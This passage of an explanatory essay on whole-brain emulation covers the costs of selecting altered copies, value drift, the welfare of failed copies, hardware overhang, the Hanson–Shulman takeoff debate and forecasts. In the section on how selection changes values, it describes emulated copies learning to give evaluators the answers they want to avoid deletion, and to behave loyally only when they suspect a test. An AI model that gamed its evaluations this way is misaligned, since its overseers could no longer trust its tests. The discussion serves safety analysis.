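*Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion, reaches the opposite conclusion about cost. Its opening contributor thinks emulations would be so easy to alter and improve that they would be only a brief stage of technology, and that experiments would be very cheap, with billions possible from a single set of instructions. Writing the instructions would be cheap, but running a billion six-month tests on whole minds would cost $35 quadrillion. The claim is more plausible for pieces of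 brain tissue, since a single GPU can already run a square millimetre of simulated cortex faster than real time, though a piece that small can't perform tasks such as proving theorems.

Engineers could save most of the money by dropping bad variants early. They might test all 1,000 for one subjective week and continue with only the best 50. The first week would cost $1.3 billion and the remaining tests about $1.8 billion, so twenty generations would cost around $62 billion. However, a one-week test favours edits that work quickly, and it would probably eliminate a copy who learned slowly at first but later far surpassed the others.

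### Simulated drugs and stimulation

Engineers could also start with changes that people have already tried on themselves, such as taking drugs. According to *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, they could make any neuron fire at any moment, set how much of a neurotransmitter it releases, and choose the number of receptors on its surface, including in patterns that no brain produces naturally. A simulated drug could act on only one region of the brain. It could not damage the liver, and the engineers could stop its direct action instantly, although anything the mind had learned under its influence would remain.

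This only works if the functional model includes the relevant chemistry. Methylphenidate, the drug in Ritalin, slows the removal of dopamine from the space around neurons, so it would have no effect in a model without dopamine.

Drugs have not made healthy people much more intelligent. Caffeine, nicotine and amphetamine shorten reaction times but seem to do little for memory or accuracy. There is somewhat better evidence that methylphenidate and the wakefulness-promoting drug modafinil improve both. Caffeine and modafinil also work considerably better in people who are short of sleep. An emulated worker need never be short of sleep, because her employer can restart her from a rested state, as Shulman proposed. A simulated stimulant would therefore help her less. Even a drug that raised her scores by a fifth of a standard deviation would add only 3 IQ points, and she couldn't keep gaining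 3 more each time she doubled the dose.

Electrical stimulation can improve performance on some narrow tasks. TsviBT doubts that magnetic stimulation would do more than remove inhibitions or shake someone out of an unhelpful state, since people sometimes reach their best thinking without it. TsviBT dismisses drugs and brain training as too weak to matter. These are one writer's judgements rather than measurements, but they fit the evolutionary argument fairly well, because evolution could have made the kind of change that merely turns an existing control up or down.

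TsviBT is more hopeful about editing many genes in an adult's brain cells, and optimistically estimates that this could add at most 2 or 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. The same edits would do more in an embryo, because by adulthood many of the genes are no longer active and some periods for learning have passed. Engineers could make the equivalent change in every cell of an emulation, which is difficult in a living brain, but only if their model were detailed enough to include how genes act.

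TsviBT also suggests finding the chemical signals that let children learn so readily and switching them on again in adults. But an adult's brain may have pruned away the long-range connections that a child would have used. An engineer could add synapses to an emulation, but would again have to guess where they should go.

Mild edits like these could still supply the variation for selection. The engineers could try 1,000 combinations of doses and brain regions, within ranges that people are known to tolerate, instead of 1,000 random changes. Both the average harm and the spread of effects would probably be smaller.

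### How selection changes values

A copy's score can rise because she thinks better or because she wants different things. Suppose one variant of the mathematician no longer misses her family, so she spends her evenings on the problems and solves more of them than the others. Engineers trying to increase intelligence would then select a variant who scored higher because her motivation had changed.

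Mennen considers this the main danger. Since nobody understands brains well, it would be very hard to select for intelligence without causing "significant value drift", and a careless project would probably produce a superhuman mind with values its makers would not have chosen.

As a rough calculation, let τ be the typical amount by which one edit shifts some trait, such as concern for other people. If the trait is unrelated to test scores, it drifts at random, typically moving √20 × τ, or about 4.5τ, in either direction after twenty generations. If the trait is even slightly correlated with scores, selection pushes it the same way every time. With a correlation of only −0.1, each generation lowers it by 0.32τ on average, which is too little to notice, but twenty generations lower it by 6.5τ, more than the typical random drift.

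TsviBT argues that an emulation might have the wrong motives even before selection begins. The structures beneath the cortex have a lot to do with what a person values, and they are more varied than the cortex, so modeling them accurately would take much more work. People who built an emulation by filling in details and seeing what works might get its reasoning right long before its motives.

Engineers could also test for values and reject any copy who seems colder or less honest than the original. But a copy who knows that they delete the failures has a reason to give the answers they want, and she will get better at this as she becomes cleverer. Disguising the tests as real situations would not entirely solve this. Hanson expects emulated minds to agree to live through occasional simulations that they can't tell from reality, and therefore to suspect a simulation whenever something unusual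 happens. He thinks this would make them especially loyal in unusual situations, but it would also be hard to tell whether they were loyal only because they suspected a test.

Mennen proposes to limit the drift by leaving a long time between generations. The improved minds could use that time to study the procedure and change it so that the next generation drifts less. If one winner thought for five subjective years, the pause would last one calendar year and cost about $350 million, or 1 per cent of what the engineers spend on testing a generation. But twenty such pauses would take twenty years, and a rival who skipped them would finish in two years.

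Mennen also proposes stopping early. Once the copies were somewhat more intelligent than any human, but before their values had changed much, they could give up selection and work on designing a safe AI from scratch. This too fails if anyone else continues selection. Mennen therefore thinks emulation would be safer if governments regulated it heavily, or a single organisation controlled it, than if it were widely available.

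Slow testing does give overseers an advantage. Judging a mind takes as long as the mind needs to attempt something difficult, so unaltered emulations running at the same speed would have six subjective months to examine each generation. Mennen also points out that the project would start with a human's values and would only have to avoid corrupting them. Likely failures include minds with partly corrupted values, and the results could range from the best achievable outcome to extinction. Mennen thinks outcomes worse than extinction are slightly more likely on this route than with an AI built from scratch, because human brains already have a capacity for malice.

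djbinder is not convinced that a human starting point is worth much. Engineers would find it hard to interpret what each change had done, probably harder than in an artificial system whose architecture they had designed. Even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in circumstances so unlike anything she had known. And the plan would require everyone to hold back from improving other kinds of AI, which djbinder expects to be better and easier to improve by the time anyone can emulate a brain.

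### The copies that fail

Twenty generations of 1,000 copies make 20,000 people, of whom the engineers keep twenty. If each lives for six subjective months, they live for 10,000 years in total. Mennen expects many of them to be psychologically broken, because the average change to a brain makes it worse. This damage would barely reduce the calculated gain from selection. If half the copies in a generation were too confused or distressed to finish the test, the engineers would choose from 500 instead of 1,000, and the 3.24 in the formula would fall only to 3.04.

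Early screening would help with this problem as well as with the cost. Stopping 950 of every 1,000 copies after a week would reduce the total to less than 900 subjective years. The engineers could also stop a distressed copy and go back to her saved state. Hanson imagines an emulated society dealing with depression or lovesickness this way. The mathematician would not remember the distress, but a copy would still have experienced it.

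She could agree to all this before the first copy was made. Her consent is easiest to accept if, like the people Shulman describes, she doesn't mind losing a recent copy. Her consent is less convincing for a copy whose brain the engineers have altered, because nobody asked that copy and it may not share her view.

The need for consent also affects who takes part. The first scans will probably destroy the brain, so the first emulated minds may come from people unusually willing to take risks. Of these, only those who aren't horrified at making thousands of damaged versions of themselves will run selection on themselves. Mennen worries that both steps exclude cautious people, who would be most likely to take the danger of drifting values seriously.

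## Whether the gains would arrive gradually or suddenly

Testing 1,000 altered copies of an emulated mathematician, or hiring out 1,000 unaltered copies, requires the hardware to run them. Whether the builders of the first emulated mind would have that hardware depends on which part of the technology they finished last.

If computing power is the last requirement to be met, the builders will already have a scan and a functional model, and they will start the emulation as soon as they can afford a machine that barely runs it. The mind will be slow and expensive to run, and further gains will have to wait for better or cheaper machines. If the scan or the functional model comes last, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and the builders may be able to run many copies, or a fast one, within days. This spare computing power is called a hardware overhang.

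### Which technology comes last

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made a similar argument about AI in a 2010 talk, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the software is fairly easy to write, the first human-level AI will appear when the largest computers can only just run it, and the change will be more gradual. If the software is hard to write, computers will have become much more powerful by the time someone succeeds, and the change will be sharp. Sandberg added that emulation carries the same risk of sharp change if its builders get stuck on the neuroscience.

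*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg 2014) estimates how likely hardware, neuroscience and scanning each are to be the last technology ready. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios with random values for the detail an emulation needs, the project's budget, the growth of computing power, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. Hardware came last in 56 per cent of scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. With a different set of historical data on computing, hardware came last in only 32 per cent and neuroscience in 51 per cent.

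The order also affects how much warning people get. If hardware comes last, researchers will already have emulated smaller animals, and everyone can see that emulating a human brain only requires a bigger computer. If neuroscience comes last, Sandberg thinks the breakthrough could follow a long period of seemingly no progress.

At the end of 2026, hardware looks unlikely to be the last requirement for emulation to be met, since nobody has the scan or the functional model for even one mind. A forecast that djbinder uses puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 40 million H100s, enough to run 2,000 emulated minds if each needs 20,000. One per cent of the stock could run 20.

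An overhang only helps someone who can pay to use the hardware, though. At djbinder's price of $40,000 an hour per mind, running 1,000 copies would cost $40 million an hour. Hardware could also become the bottleneck again if an accurate functional model needed far more detail than djbinder assumes.

### A hundredfold overhang

If one emulated mind needs 20,000 H100s and the builders can use 2 million, they can run 100 copies at once, each as fast as the first.

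Giving all the hardware to one mind would help much less. The arithmetic for each step would take almost no time, but the processors would still have to exchange spikes. If they do this after every step and each exchange takes 5 microseconds, the mind can run at only about 20 times real time, compared with 6 on the original hardware. Exchanging spikes less often would raise this limit, if the brain's shortest delays allowed it.

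With an exchange after every step, the 100 copies would together do about 600 years of work in a calendar year, and the single fast mind would do 20. The fast mind would still finish a long proof first if every step depended on the one before.

### Hanson and Shulman on what happens next

In November 2008 Robin Hanson and Shulman disagreed about how quickly improvements would follow the first emulation. Their posts appear in a book that Hanson and Yudkowsky published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for a sudden, self-reinforcing rise in an AI's abilities.)

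In "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson expected dozens of groups to compete once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The winner's first emulation would be very expensive to run, but its engineers would easily cut the cost by several orders of magnitude before progress slowed. Sales would begin when an emulated worker cost less than a human one, and regulators and customers might take months or years to accept the product. Hanson doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. He concluded that the whole economy would settle into a new, faster rate of growth, with no single project far enough ahead to take over the world.

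Shulman concluded in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" that with little hardware, diminishing returns would use up each gain, while a large supply would cause an intelligence explosion. Once an emulation costs less to run than the wages it could earn, the project can copy its own engineers instead of hiring more people, and progress then depends on how much hardware it can get. A national government could give it a large share of the country's server farms. A few thousand human engineers would still have been making progress when the copying began, so Shulman expected millions of emulated ones to make far more.

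He described the process with three quantities. The project's knowledge, s, is the number of researcher-years it has spent on improving emulations. Its hardware is h, and its efficiency, e, is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Efficiency rises with knowledge, so:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

In this equation, more hardware brings the same improvements sooner, but it can't prevent diminishing returns. Suppose a project has accumulated 10,000 researcher-years and has enough hardware for 1,000 emulated engineers. If efficiency doubles whenever knowledge doubles, both will double about every seven years. With 100 times the hardware, they will double every 25 days.

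If efficiency instead rises only with the square root of knowledge, the first three doublings of efficiency take 73, 146 and 292 days with the larger supply of hardware. The engineers still make their emulations eight times as efficient in less than a year and a half, but progress keeps slowing. Hardware alone therefore can't determine whether there is an explosion, though a large overhang could make even slowing progress look sudden to everyone else.

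The equation also counts 100,000 engineers working for one year as equal to 1,000 working for a century. But Shulman and Sandberg said in their 2010 talk that 10,000 researchers probably could not do in a year what 1,000 could do in ten, because they must see the results of some experiments before designing the next ones.

Hanson's main objection was that a project would give up income by using its emulations for its own research. If it could rent out an emulated engineer for $100 an hour, using that engineer itself would cost it $100 an hour in lost income, even if the hardware cost only $10. Shulman replied that the only project with cheap emulations would get far more research for its money than anyone else, and could keep its method secret while it improved. The economist James Miller pointed out that a rival expected to make a profit could borrow whatever it needed. These arguments matter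 a great deal for whether one project would pull ahead of the others, but less for how fast emulated minds as a whole would improve, since Hanson also expected rapid growth.

### Economic change without smarter minds

A million copies of a competent engineer could transform an industry within months, even though none of them would be a better engineer than the original. Shulman wrote of a workforce equal to tens or hundreds of millions of Einsteins and von Neumanns, but the talent of the first such workforce would come from the choice of whom to scan. Efficiency in his equation could rise a thousandfold without any researcher becoming more intelligent.

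In the same debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky said emulations were "just people in silicon instead of carbon", and Hanson's scenario was more of the same but faster. He also thought that engineers who could make an emulation a thousand times more efficient without driving it insane would know enough to upgrade its mind. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed, so it could be made much more efficient.

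djbinder's estimate partly supports Hanson. A programmer could make the simulation event-driven, for a 10- to 50-fold saving, without knowing anything about how people think. Other savings might require more understanding. To delete synapses safely, for example, engineers would have to know which ones a person could do without.

Cheap copies could still lead to smarter minds indirectly, by staffing a large research programme on intelligence or providing variants for a selection programme. But either programme would have to succeed, and how soon it did would depend on the difficulty of the problem as well as the size of the overhang.

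### Grace's puzzle

The first emulation might itself also be a sudden jump. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) observed that technology almost always improves fairly smoothly, but that emulation looks like an exception because its builders would be "stealing" a finished design from nature. She compared this to stealing nanotechnology that an advanced civilisation keeps in a locked room nearby. People could get steadily better at picking locks for years and still have no nanotechnology until they got the door open. Grace found it strange that people also expected AI designed from scratch to arrive with a jump, but for entirely different reasons, and asked whether something connected the two.

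One participant, Cyan, suggested that both involve intelligence acting on itself. Grace answered that this could explain rapid progress after the first emulation, but not a leap from earlier machines to that emulation, because no emulated mind would yet exist to contribute.

Other participants looked for precedents. Paul Crowley mentioned nuclear bombs, which were far more powerful than any earlier bomb, and a cipher called Nimbus. Its designer believed that an attacker would have to try all 2¹²⁸ possible keys, but within a year someone found a method that took about 2¹⁰ steps. SilentCal suggested records, such as the height of the tallest building, that jump when people adopt a fundamentally different approach. Grace replied that most of those jumps were only about 10 per cent, whereas people who talk about sudden progress in AI seem to mean improvements of more than 100 times.

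Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, thought the lock-picking comparison was apt but too simple, because researchers can learn useful things from a brain long before they can copy all of it. They might, for example, use a principle from the visual system to build better cameras. Each such discovery would narrow the gap between the best existing machines and an emulated mind. But he agreed that the first emulation could be a huge jump if scanning and computing became very good while neuroscience stayed very bad. On his view, then, the jump depends on how much understanding a copy requires, and Hanson and Byrnes disagree about that. Grace still expected a jump if most of the benefit came from copying, and suggested imagining many locked boxes instead of one room.

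### Whether partial copies would smooth the jump

The first human emulation probably won't be an accurate copy of a healthy adult. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains, which would produce a generic emulation without any particular person's memories. If it had to learn everything from scratch, twenty subjective years of upbringing and education would take four calendar years at 5 times real time and cost about $1.4 billion in computing at djbinder's price. The builders could then copy the result, but everyone would have had four years to anticipate it.

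The economic value of emulation need not jump from nothing to the value of a complete worker. An emulation of a particular person might at first work for only a few minutes before its errors built up. An emulated accountant who became confused after five minutes couldn't prepare a tax return, but might answer a short question. One who lasted an hour could do any job that fits into an hour, if her employer restarted her from a saved state each time. As engineers corrected the learning rules, she could take on jobs that lasted a day, then a month, and the value of emulation would rise with each improvement.

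This smoothing depends on the errors shrinking gradually. Engineers might correct a hundred minor faults with little effect, then fix one plasticity rule and find that an emulation which used to fail after ten minutes can work for a year.

Miller described a more gradual start in the 2008 debate. A group with $300 million could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for a thousand hours. That would be long enough to prove that it had created an emulated mind, even one that ran at a tenth of human speed. The mind would be useless as a worker, but people would expect cheaper ones to follow and would change their plans years before emulations affected the economy. At the prices in djbinder's memo, running one mind for a thousand hours would cost only $40 million.

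Early demonstrations can also mislead people about how close the technology is. After the release of the male fly's wiring map in September 2026, people posted videos of virtual fly brains playing the video games Beat Saber and Doom. Mineault (2026) found in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that most of the demonstrations whose source code he could locate did not connect the fly's senses to its movements through the whole brain. The Beat Saber fly had trained on one song, made little use of what it saw and could not play other songs. After several years of such videos, the public might not notice when one showed a real emulation.

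Byrnes expects brain-inspired AI to come before the first emulation. That AI may smooth the change more than damaged emulations would, because it would narrow the gap between the best existing machine and an emulated mind, though it could arrive suddenly too.

### Current forecasts

MIT's McGovern Institute reports that many neuroscientists consider whole brain emulation beyond current technology and computing power. Schons, who thought the idea absurd in 2023 but has since changed his mind, gives a timeline he calls optimistic. He thinks researchers could emulate a brain of fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, in three to eight years. If they succeed, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

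Schons says either project could easily cost ten times his estimate, and the mouse project could take ten years longer. The human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, finishing as late as the 2090s. He also doubts that AI will shorten the schedule as much as recent progress might suggest, because much of the work involves handling tissue and each stage depends on earlier ones.

Sandberg's 2014 model gave a median date of 2064 among the scenarios in which emulation arrived, and half of them fell between 2053 and 2080. He warned that the model mainly combined his own guesses, so its rough agreement with Schons is weak evidence.

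A project announced in November 2026 might not produce an emulation any sooner. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. A model trained to match recordings could succeed as a simulation without being an emulation, and according to the magazine, questions remain about whether the project is feasible or useful.

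### Competition from AI

djbinder thinks human-level AI will almost certainly come before the first emulated mind. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that prediction markets and models based on computing power centre on the 2030s for such AI. A 2023 survey of experts gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but the previous year's survey had given a date 13 years later, so opinion was moving quickly.

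AI might also speed up the development of emulation. djbinder estimates that a superintelligent AI would need at least six months, and more likely over a year, to produce a human emulation. Neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. The AI would then have to test its methods on a mouse, and preparing and scanning a human brain would take another two to four months. So in this case, emulated minds would arrive after an AI that was already more intelligent than they were.

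The first emulated minds would also be expensive. An hour of computing costs $40,000 and produces between one and five hours of emulated work, depending on the mind's speed. Each hour of work therefore costs $8,000 to $40,000, which is 40 to 200 times the roughly $200 an hour for a senior human professional. Shulman's feedback loop starts only when an emulation costs less than the wages it can earn. If the first emulated mind cost this much, its owners would not want to fill offices with copies, even if there were a large hardware overhang.

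Emulation compares even less favorably with AI. djbinder calculates that the 20,000 H100s needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading language model, and that having an emulated person write a 2,000-word memo would cost about a million times as much as having the model write it.

The million-to-one figure compares several hours of a person's work with a single answer from a model, a comparison that is less useful now that AI agents work on a task for hours. As of December 2026, agents can often complete programming work that would occupy a skilled person for a day or more. If an agent uses ten million tokens, or fragments of words, on such a task, the cost is $300 at $30 per million, the top of djbinder's price range. An emulated programmer at 5 times real time would finish eight hours of work in 1.6 hours for $64,000, which is still about 200 times as much.

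The advantage extends beyond routine work. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. An emulated mathematician would therefore have to compete with machines that can already do original mathematics.

djbinder also considers the brain a poor base for superintelligence, partly because much of its activity has nothing to do with abstract thought. An accurate emulation has to reproduce this activity as well, whereas an AI developer can leave it out.

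A defender of emulation can reply that these costs describe the hardware of 2026, while the first human emulation may be more than twenty years away. If the cost of running an emulation falls only 1.6-fold every two years, the rate at which Zanichelli and colleagues say memory bandwidth has grown, it would match the cost of djbinder's human professional between 2042 and 2049, about when Schons expects the first emulation. Shulman's loop could then begin almost immediately. However, the same hardware would make AI cheaper too, so emulations could become as cheap as human workers and still cost more than AI.

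Engineers might also compress an emulation by training a smaller network to behave like it. djbinder cites an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith that matching the brain's abilities takes about 10¹⁵ operations per second, several hundred times fewer than even an efficient emulation would need. If compression made an emulation 1,000 times cheaper to run, an hour of computing would cost $40. djbinder thinks compression could reproduce the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but doubts it would preserve how their memories and beliefs change over years. To learn those changes, the smaller network might need examples from years of an emulated life. The result might also only simulate the person.

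The strongest reply is that governments might halt the development of more powerful AI. Emulated minds would then compete with people and existing AI systems, and engineers would have time to make them cheaper. djbinder accepts that this is the best case for emulation, but guesses there is only a 1 per cent chance that both emulations are useful for reducing the risks of AI and countries can agree on a halt.

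A halt would also have to last. One with the same chance of collapsing each year and an average length of 20 years would have about a one-in-three chance of surviving the 22 years until 2048. Governments would also have to decide what to do about emulation research. If Byrnes is right, that research would produce the brain's learning algorithms before an emulated person, and anyone who wanted to break the agreement could use those algorithms to build a more powerful AI.
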